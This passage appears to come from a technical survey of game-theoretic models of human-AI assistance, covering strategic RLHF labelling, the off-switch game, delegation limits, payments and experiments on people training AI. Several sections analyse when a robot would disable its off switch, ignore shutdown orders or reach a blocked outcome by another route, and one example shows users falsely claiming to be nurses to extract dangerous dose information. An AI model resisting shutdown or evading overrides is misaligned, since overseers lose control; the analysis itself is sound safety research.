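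Standard RLHF pools labels without recording who gave them. It approaches such a system when labellers always pick the response they prefer and the training queries match those the model later receives. Each person's average reward is then the same as if the model answered every query by drawing a labeller at random and following her choice. A labeller who gives a false label only makes the response she dislikes more likely. She also cannot exaggerate how strongly she prefers a response, because consistent choices no longer count as a sign of a stronger preference. By contrast, the manipulable methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues describe choose the response with the highest total reported reward, so one strong claim can outweigh many weak ones.

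Following a random person has the same drawback as following the median. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They then fitted linear preferences to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and found that the loss was limited in all four. Even so, under both this rule and the one that maximises the total, some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses would have been better off with random answers. People had little reason to be strategic when they made these choices, so the data can't show whether anyone would lie.

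All these rules also require the robot to act against its own objective. After Ann and Ben have honestly reported 0.4 and 0.8, a robot that maximises the sum of their rewards would choose 0.6 over the median of 0.5. If they expect it to choose 0.6, they will exaggerate again, so the median keeps their reports honest only if the designer can commit the robot to it before they report.

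## Letting the human decide: deference and binding limits on the robot

A robot that is unsure what the human wants can leave the decision to her instead of inferring her preferences from her behaviour. This suits a human who knows what she wants, but a robot with its own reward will defer willingly only in some cases. In the others, someone has to bind the robot in advance.

### The off-switch game

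Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. R has an action in mind that is worth U to H. She knows U, while R has only a probability distribution over it. R can

- act at once, which means bypassing or disabling its off switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the action and wait while H either allows it or switches R off.

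Both players receive the same payoff. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting earns R the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. That average can't be lower than E[U] or 0, so waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if R thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose R thinks the action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once earns 0.8 on average, while waiting earns 0.9 because H stops the action whenever it would be worth −1.

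The advantage of waiting shrinks as R becomes more confident about U. If its belief is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the expected value of waiting is 0.083 higher than that of acting. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference is only 0.004.

Human error can outweigh this small advantage. If H makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting earns 0.9 − ε in the first example, so R waits only if she is wrong less than 10% of the time, which is how often R would be wrong acting alone. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her, so it will not defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this reasonable in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. They also warn designers against making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Such a robot defers more readily but is less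 useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Later models of the human

In the original analysis, a human who errs follows a fixed formula and isn't a player in the usual sense. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) treats her as a rational player whose utility function is partly random. With some probability she has her true utility function, and otherwise she has its exact opposite and makes the wrong choice on purpose. The game has a common payoff in the first case and is zero-sum in the second.

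This version allows any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes, and R's choice depends on which mistakes H makes. In the example above, suppose H stops every harmful action but also a fifth of the good ones. Waiting then earns 0.72 and acting at once earns 0.8, so R acts. If she instead allows every good action and half of the harmful ones, waiting earns 0.85 and R defers. The conflict in this model comes entirely from her mistakes, because R still maximises her true payoff.

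*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which H tells R about her preferences. She might compare pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and sometimes make mistakes when two recipes are almost equally good. R estimates her utility function from these comparisons and then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep to the old one or ask her. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never asked, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If there is a penalty for asking, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even when H is perfectly rational.

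Benavoli and colleagues also prove that H has no reason to lie in her comparisons. The proof assumes that R maximises her utility, which is the case b = 0 of the cheap-talk model.

Their follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), keeps the shared utility but lets H say that she cannot compare two options. If she has to choose between them anyway, she may choose differently on different days. R would mistake this inconsistency for error and so have less reason to defer to her.

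### When the action is worth different amounts

Now let the action be worth U to the human and V to the robot, with switching off still worth 0 to both. H allows the action only if U is positive. By waiting, R therefore earns the average of V, counting zero whenever she would stop it. Writing this average as E[V; U > 0], R defers only if

E[V; U > 0] ≥ E[V] and E[V; U > 0] ≥ 0.

The first condition means that the actions she would stop are, on average, not worth taking by R's standards. The second means that the actions she would allow are, on average, not bad for R. The two players can disagree about many individual actions and still meet both conditions.

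Suppose U has a standard normal distribution and V = U + b. Then E[V; U > 0] is 0.399 + b/2 and E[V] is b, so R defers as long as b is at most about 0.80.

| b | R's average if it waits | R's average if it acts | R's choice | H's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0 | waits | 0.399 |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.4 | waits | 0.399 |
| 0.7 | 0.749 | 0.7 | waits | 0.399 |
| 1.0 | 0.899 | 1.0 | acts | 0 |

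H loses nothing if the bias is below the threshold, but above it she loses the switch's entire value. The same limit applies to negative biases. If b is below −0.80, for instance because R's reward penalises effort, R switches itself off without asking her.

The threshold of 0.80 is the average harm the human avoids when she stops an action, so it falls as R becomes more certain that its action is good. If R's belief about U has mean 1, the threshold is 0.53 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.19 when it is 0.5. With a shared reward, learning about U weakens R's reason to defer to a rational human but cannot reverse it, whereas with a positive bias, R eventually learns enough to prefer not to defer.

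An off switch that R can disable also achieves no more here than advice that R can ignore. Suppose H can only say "go" or "stop". At b = 1, R expects to gain 0.20 from an action she wants to stop, so it ignores her. Stronger words don't help, since H would use them whenever U is negative. R follows her advice for exactly the biases at which it would leave the switch enabled.

### Deferring or inferring

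In the off-switch game, the robot can learn U only by asking H. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside a well-calibrated robot and a sufficiently rational human.

The condition matters more when the rewards differ. If R could observe U, it would act whenever U + b was positive. At b = 0.5, its average reward would be 0.698, compared with 0.649 from waiting, and H's average would fall from 0.399 to 0.352. For any nonzero bias, R does better on average by observing U and deciding for itself than by letting H decide.

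Real inferences are less accurate. Suppose R must choose in advance between relying on its own estimate of U and relying on her. At b = 0.1, it prefers its own estimate only if the correlation between that estimate and U is above about 0.995. At b = 0.5, the correlation only needs to be above 0.86. So a slightly biased robot does better to defer unless it can infer her values almost perfectly, while a strongly biased one has reason to stop asking her at a lower accuracy. These figures assume that she doesn't try to mislead R. If she did, inference would be even less attractive.

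In a single round, H has no reason to misuse the switch, because her decision determines whether R acts. If R also uses that decision to predict what she thinks of later actions, the decision becomes a demonstration, and she may stop a harmless action to discourage R from taking others.

An unbiased robot may also refuse to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can lead a robot to avoid shutdown even if the human is rational and both have the same payoff. For instance, R might know that the action is worth y more to both players than H can see. If H doesn't allow for this, y affects R's choice exactly as b did, and R acts alone when y is above 0.80. But here H is better off on average when R acts alone.

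### Choosing from a limited range

Most decisions have more options than yes and no. Economists study them as delegation problems, in which a principal who lacks information lets an informed but biased agent choose from a set of permitted decisions. Holmström introduced the model in 1977. In an assistance game, R is the principal because it controls the action and lacks the information, even though it is supposed to work for H.

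In the quadratic benchmark, R could let H choose any action. She would choose θ and lose nothing, while R, whose best action is θ + b, would lose b². At b = 0.1 this loss is 0.010, about a third of the 0.031 R loses with free reports.

R can do slightly better by setting a floor f and letting H choose any action from f upwards. She chooses θ if it is above f and f otherwise. R's expected loss is

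b²(1 − f) + [(f − b)³ + b³]/3.

The first term covers people whose θ is above the floor and the second covers everyone else. The derivative with respect to f is (f − b)² − b², which is zero at f = 2b. R's loss is then b² − 4b³/3 and H's is 8b³/3.

A result in Ball and Gao (2023), *Benefiting from Bias*, leads to the same floor more directly. In their model the agent wants higher decisions than the principal, so the principal sets a cap. The best cap is the principal's favourite decision given that the state is high enough for the cap to bind. Here the bias runs the other way, so R sets a floor, which should be its favourite action given that θ is below the floor. The average θ there is f/2, so f = f/2 + b, which gives f = 2b.

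| b | R's loss, free reports | H's loss, free reports | R's loss if it obeys | Floor | R's loss with floor | H's loss with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0100 | 0.2 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 | 0.0400 | 0.4 | 0.0293 | 0.0213 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.1733 | 0.0900 | 0.6 | 0.0540 | 0.0720 |

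At b = 0.1, the floor of 0.2 cuts R's loss by more than two thirds and H's by more than nine tenths, compared with free reports. At b = 0.3, H's reports give R no information, and full obedience is worse for R than ignoring her, but a floor still helps both of them. The floor stops helping only at b = 1/2, where it reaches the top of the range.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal should delegate fully rather than rely on communication, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to what the principal doesn't know. In the benchmark, R prefers obedience to free reports up to b = 0.289, where b² equals the variance of θ. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off. A person who expects R to overrule some of her choices will choose with the veto in mind, so her choice again becomes partly a strategic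 message.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that the best set of permitted decisions is a single range when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found that with enough disagreement the best rule jumps from one decision to another. According to Ball and Gao, the best set can shrink to two decisions when the bias varies strongly with the state.

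To see why, imagine a recommender system whose reward favours exaggerating mild tastes. Users' ideal points are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. The system's ideal recommendation is 0 for a user at 0.4 and 1 for a user at 0.6, rising linearly in between. If it obeys its users, its loss is 0.053. If it offers them only 0.25 and 0.75, users below 0.5 choose 0.25, users above 0.5 choose 0.75, and its loss falls to 0.021.

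Users lose 0.041 on average under this scheme, but they would have lost only 0.003 if the system had learned nothing and played 0.5 for everyone. Melumad and Shibano's abstract describes the same pattern, in which introducing communication helps the decision-maker and hurts the informed party when the two disagree enough.

In all these models, the informed party already knows the state. Ball and Gao study an agent who must make an effort to learn it, as H might if she hasn't thought about what she wants. If the bias is small, the best set of permitted decisions has a gap around the decision the agent would make uninformed, which makes staying uninformed less attractive. For some levels of required effort, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none, because the gap then harms the principal less.

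### Why a promise makes honesty possible

R can also implement the floor by asking H for θ and promising to play the larger of her report and 0.2. H then has no reason to lie, since no other report would bring R's action closer to what she wants. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) quotes Holmström's observation that delegating a decision is equivalent to asking for information and promising to act on it in a particular way.

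This is an example of the revelation principle. For any procedure R can commit to, and any equilibrium strategy for H in it, R could instead ask H for θ directly, work out what she would have done with that θ, and carry out the result. If H could gain by lying about θ, she could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if she had a different θ, so her original strategy would not have been a best response. A designer looking for the best rule can therefore consider only rules under which honesty is optimal. The menus that deter a follower from imitating another type use the same idea.

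The principle implies that R can learn θ only if it agrees not to use it entirely for its own ends. R would like to learn θ and play θ + b, but H doesn't report honestly under that rule. Every rule under which she does report honestly amounts to letting her pick her favourite from the set of actions the rule can produce.

By the same principle, letting H choose can do no better than a central rule that decides based on H's report of θ. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein make this point in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* before studying contracts that can cover only a limited number of contingencies. That limit matters for a robot whose designer can't list a response to everything a person might want.

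### The temptation to break it

Suppose R has promised to respect the floor and H, at θ = 0.5, chooses 0.5. R now knows θ and could play 0.6, which would cut its loss in that round from 0.01 to zero. If H expects this, she will choose something lower than 0.5, and the players are back to free reports. Only people below the floor can trust R without a binding promise, because their average θ is 0.1 and R would choose 0.2 for them anyway.

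R may keep its promises to protect its reputation. In *Relational Delegation*, a long-lived principal deals with a new agent each round, and everyone learns the state afterwards. Alonso and Matouschek describe delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned", because the principal can always take them back. Once the principal breaks a promise, later agents treat it as they would if the game had only one round.

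At b = 0.1, a robot that breaks its promise gains at most 0.01 once and then loses 0.022 in every later round. It therefore keeps the promise if its discount factor is above about 0.31. This holds only if future users see what the robot has done and the robot values serving them.

A more direct solution is to give R no choice. If H's thermostat controls the boiler and R can't override it, she doesn't have to trust R's promise. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much this kind of control can matter when the programmers have made a mistake. In its example, R chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to H, and a risky one, worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with both values of θ equally likely. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error makes R value the risky action at 54 when θ = 1.

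A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever H tells it, and ignores an order to shut down. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers H's average payoff by 2.5. She can earn at most 2 otherwise, so her average payoff is negative. If the programmers hard-code R to obey a shutdown order, she can ask for the safe action and shut R down if it does anything else, which gives her an average payoff of 0.9.

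But the override works only if R has to pass through a state where the human can use it. When Carey gives R another route to the same outcome and a trivial benefit for taking it, a faulty robot takes that route and the game is again a losing one for the human. Similarly, a robot that can't override the thermostat might warm the room by closing the windows.

Other designs try to remove the incentive to disobey from R's objective. The follow-up paper by Benavoli and colleagues gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of task success can outweigh disobeying it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several separate reward functions in strict order, and the safety ones act as hard constraints before the robot considers its task. In the benchmark, a robot with this kind of ranking would never weigh the 0.01 it could gain against its promise,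 but it would still need a definition of disobedience that covered the windows.

### Payments

Payments can also align incentives. The best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss she causes the others by taking part. Ann and Ben, who want 0.4 and 0.8, would get 0.6. Without Ann, Ben would get 0.8 and lose nothing, so Ann pays 0.04, which is his loss at 0.6. Ben pays the same amount for Ann's loss.

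Ann's total loss is 0.08 if she is honest. If she reports 0, the robot plays 0.4, which leaves her with no loss of her own, but she pays 0.16 for Ben's loss. The payment makes her count his loss as her own, so honesty is her best strategy whatever he reports.

The scheme assumes that people can measure their losses in money and that money matters equally to everyone. The payments also have to go outside the household, because returning them in amounts that depend on the reports would give people new reasons to lie. If nobody else benefits from the money, Ann and Ben lose 0.16 in total, compared with 0.10 under the median rule, which needs no payments.

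Another problem arises when R's own reward depends on θ. In the benchmark at b = 0.1, the action that minimises the combined loss is θ + 0.05. But the mechanism has to calculate R's loss from H's report, and the result is 0.0025 whatever she reports. Her payment never changes, so at θ = 0.5 she reports 0.45 and gets exactly what she wants. Charging her for low reports would make her report honestly again. At the rate needed for R to play θ + b, though, she would pay 0.1 on average. This matches the burned money described earlier, except that R's operator would receive it.

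### Could the designer have fixed the reward instead?

In some cases there is no point in studying binding limits on a misaligned robot, because anyone who can bind it to a rule can presumably also change its reward. In the benchmark, for example, a designer who knew b and cared only about H could subtract b from R's target and would need no floor.

An operator with interests of his own would choose differently. At b = 0.1, he loses 0.031 if R is free to respond to reports, 0.010 if he gives it H's reward, and 0.0087 if he binds it to the floor. Binding R is therefore much better for him than leaving it free, and slightly better than aligning it with H.

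A designer on H's side may not know how R's reward differs from H's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a robot's reward to the incomplete contracts that economists study, because neither can cover every situation in advance. Carey argues that verifying one small module that obeys shutdown orders is more realistic than getting an entire reward function and prior right.

The benchmark supports this argument. Suppose the designer believes that b is 0.1, but it is really 0.2. If he subtracts 0.1 from R's target, a bias of 0.1 remains, and H loses 0.041 with free reports. If he instead binds R to the floor of 0.2, she loses 0.0027, because her loss then depends only on the floor. R loses 0.035, against 0.029 with the ideal floor of 0.4. The floor therefore protects H from a mistake about the bias better than the corrected reward does, provided that the designer has foreseen every way R could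 affect the temperature.

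## How people behave when a learning system's goals differ from theirs

The models so far assume that a person can work out how a learning system will use her behaviour and will change what she does if this gets her a better result. In experiments, people do act differently when a system is learning from them, but not always in the way that would earn them the most.

### Paying to make an AI fair

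In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used this game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* to test whether people respond differently when their answers train an AI.

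In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds as responders. The sum was always $10, and the proposer was an AI in half the rounds and another person in the rest. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. They told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. These participants also saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

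The people who were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the other group did, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The difference on unfair offers was modest, at about 0.36 standard deviations (converted from the paper's test statistics).

Participants also gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. Only one round, drawn at random, counted for payment, and participants received 5% of what they had earned in it. If all six amounts came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average. In the later session the rate rose to 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would have earned a participant 45 cents more if that round counted. The result therefore fits ordinary self-interest, with people accepting a small loss now for better offers later.

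The second experiment removed that motive for some participants. It had a control group of 101 people, a group of 127 who expected to face the AI they trained, and a group of 107 who knew that only other people would face it. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other. They also rejected more fair offers, apparently because they turned down $4 more often. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which nobody in the study would face the AI, with very similar results.

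Someone who cares only about her own payoff has no reason to reject more offers when the AI will face other people. If she also cares how the AI treats them, her reward r_H includes their outcomes, and the rejections make sense as a way to shape its behaviour. But this doesn't explain why people did the same when nobody would meet the AI. The webcam icon may have made them feel watched, which may make people stricter about fairness. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the consequences. The researchers had not asked them about their motives.

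*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), a follow-up study, put fairness in conflict with self-interest. The AI learned how to respond to offers instead of how to make them. Some participants expected to make offers to this AI later, so they would have gained by teaching it to accept very little. With $10 to split, a proposer keeps $9 if the AI accepts $1, but only $6 if it rejects anything below $4. Accepting unfair offers would have earned these participants more in both sessions, yet across three experiments people rejected them. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

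Whether this behaviour misleads the AI depends on what its designer wants it to learn. Suppose a person normally accepts $2 but rejects anything below $4 when training an AI. If the AI is meant to make offers that people consider fair, her training behaviour may be the better guide. If it is meant to keep as much money as possible, it will learn to keep $6 when it could have kept $8. The seller in the pricing game lost revenue in the same way, but here the person may only want the AI to be fair.

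The researchers never told participants how the AI they were training would learn. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt if they knew, for example by punishing low offers more harshly if the AI was trying to maximise its own reward. Telling participants how the AI learns would bring the experiment closer to an assistance game in which the human and the AI have different rewards.

The change in behaviour can also outlast the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. The researchers invited participants back to play and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept their changed behaviour, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit.

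One test for telling strategy from error is to observe a person when she believes the robot is not learning. But if she has trained a robot before, she may keep the behaviour she adopted for training. To get a clean baseline, the researcher would have to observe her before she first trains anything.

In the 2023 experiments, people treated AI and human offers alike, though Treiman and colleagues suggest the online setting and the anonymous silhouettes they used for both may have hidden a difference. Other studies find one. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people whose partner was an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games tested, including an ultimatum game. The difference may depend on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 604 Americans with 600 people in Japan in two one-shot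 games. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. A robot that predicts people's behaviour from data collected in one country may therefore predict behaviour poorly in another.

### Listeners who train a recommender

Users of recommender systems have more practice at training an algorithm, and they receive the recommendations that result. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* tests whether users change their behaviour to influence what the algorithm recommends. The researchers built a music player and analysed data from 657 people, who each used it for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song.

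The researchers told half of the participants that the music player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that it was learning what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group received no such information. The player chose songs at random throughout, so participants' choices could not affect what they heard next.

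People who heard that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that listening time mattered. The group with no information fell in between. The prospect of personal recommendations also led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and click 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. They listened to each song for about 18% less time, as if they were sorting through the music to give the algorithm more feedback instead of enjoying it.

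Participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but that is unlikely to explain all of their behaviour. People who received the instructions about listening time used likes less, even though those instructions did not mention likes. People who had heard nothing about how the algorithm learned also behaved differently when they were promised recommendations.

One result fits the theory less well. If people use information about an algorithm to get better recommendations, the information should affect them more when they expect to receive recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence of this. People who expected no recommendations also adapted to the information, perhaps because they wanted the algorithm to learn what people like, or because they were used to training their own music apps.

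The people with the most to gain responded more to the promise of recommendations. The promise added 4.7 likes and dislikes among those who used Spotify or similar services more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among less frequent users. Age made less difference than the researchers expected. Participants under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older ones mainly used likes and the player's other controls.

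The experiment cannot show whether people were teaching the algorithm or misleading it, because the researchers did not know what music each person liked. Their survey suggests that people do both. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because she loved the band and wanted to hear similar music. Her thumbs-up misstated her opinion of the song but helped the algorithm learn her taste, much as choosing (1,1) helped the robot in the shared-reward paperclip game. Another participant clicked "like" on YouTube videos he disliked and "dislike" on ones he enjoyed, to stop the site from working out exactly what he wanted.

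About 47% of the survey answers described clear attempts to influence an algorithm in everyday life, 28% described none, and the rest were unclear. These figures are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The survey question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it.

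A platform that ignores this behaviour can draw the wrong conclusion from its tests. Suppose a new algorithm gets more likes than the old one. Users may prefer its recommendations, or they may find them worse and be using the like button more often to correct them. The platform cannot tell which from the number of likes alone.

### People who take a robot's actions at face value

To steer a robot well, a person needs to know its objective, which the human in Losey and Sadigh's games does not. They compare four strategies for the robot, each of which is optimal for a different kind of human:

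- The Nash robot acts as if she already knew its objective.
- The optimistic robot assumes that it can convince her it has any objective it likes.
- The Bayesian robot treats her as fully rational, so she realises that its actions may be meant to influence her.
- The trusting-model robot expects her to learn from its actions but to assume that they are not meant to influence her.

The trusting human makes the same mistake as a robot that uses ordinary IRL, and can be steered in the same way.

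In the plate game, this mistake hurt her when she began fairly sure that carrying was easy for the robot. But suspicion doesn't always help. The following results are for the case where she initially thinks the robot's cost coefficient could be anything from 0 to 1.5.

| Robot's strategy | Plates the robot brings | Plates the human brings | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
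| Optimistic, if she believes it | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Bayesian | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting model | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

After the robot brings a single plate, a trusting human estimates the robot's cost coefficient at 0.67. A rational human, who allows for a trick, estimates it at 0.57. Both estimates are well above 1/3, the threshold for taking over, so both humans carry the remaining plates. Suspicion protects the rational human only if she already has good reason to think the robot finds carrying easy.

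The robot also takes a risk when it tries to mislead the person. In the simulations where it first pulls a table the wrong way, this works if the simulated person learns from the robot's actions. If she doesn't, the robot wastes effort and can do worse than the Nash or optimistic robot. The loss is smaller if the robot assumes she learns quickly, because it then makes fewer misleading moves.

The ten volunteers in the pendulum study rated their understanding of the robot almost as highly when it deliberately unbalanced the pendulum (5.05 out of 7) as when it always helped (5.45). When it unbalanced the pendulum, they agreed much less that it was trying to keep the pendulum upright, and they reported adapting more to what it did. Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot had misled them.

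The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The rating for the robot's goal combined two statements, that the robot wanted the pendulum upright and that its objective differed from the participant's (reverse-scored). The robot's objective did differ, because its reward also depended on keeping people involved, so participants who noticed this were partly right. Participants' extra work is also ambiguous, because a falling pendulum needs more attention whatever they believe about the robot.

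The study shows that people can feel they understand a robot while misjudging part of its aim. Many participants concluded from the robot's actions that it wasn't on their side, so the study doesn't show that people assume a robot is. In Losey and Sadigh's sense of trust, a person can trust a robot she regards as an opponent, as long as she believes its actions openly reflect its goals.

### Claims that an assistant cannot check

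Developers of AI assistants publish some of their systems' intended goals, which could reduce this uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, say it covers topics including conflicting instructions, risky situations and honesty. They describe it as a "north star" towards which OpenAI is still moving its systems, so it describes intended rather than actual behaviour.

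An assistant that follows such rules will sometimes refuse a user's request, for instance because the answer could harm someone else. If the decision depends on who is asking, the user may gain by lying about themselves, which is a form of cheap talk in the game-theoretic sense.

Suppose an assistant will answer a question about dangerous drug doses only for people who say they are nurses, and cannot check whether they are. Of 1,000 people who want the answer, 900 are nurses and 100 mean to harm someone. Each answer does 1 unit of good if given to a nurse and 20 units of harm if given to one of the others. At first, only 10 of the 100 think of claiming to be nurses, so the rule does 900 − 200 = 700 units of good. Once all 100 have learned what to say, the total is 900 − 2,000 = −1,100, so refusing everyone would be better.

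A developer who tested this rule on past conversations would see only the first result. To choose well, the developer has to predict who will make the claim once people know it works. Publishing the rule helps honest users understand the assistant, but it also tells everyone else what to claim. The nurses want the same thing as the developer here, but they still may not get an answer because they make the same claim as people who mean harm.

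### Testing the equilibrium predictions

None of these experiments gives people a goal, tells them how the robot's goal differs, and then lets both sides adapt, so they don't show whether people would reach the equilibria described in earlier sections.

The linear example, with k = 1, could be turned into such an experiment. Each participant would receive a private target on a wide numerical scale, say 50, and demonstrate a number to a robot that wants a result 10 above her target. The higher her loss, as defined in the example, the less she would be paid. An honest participant would demonstrate 50, one making the best response to a credulous robot would demonstrate 45, and one playing the equilibrium would demonstrate 40. Because the researchers would know her target, they could measure how far she misrepresented it.

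In a control group, the robot would have the same target as the participant, so any gap between her target and her demonstration would probably be error. The results would help a designer choose between the two robots. If most people are honest or adjust only part of the way, a robot that expects equilibrium behaviour will overcorrect for distortion and end up 15 or 20 points above what they want.
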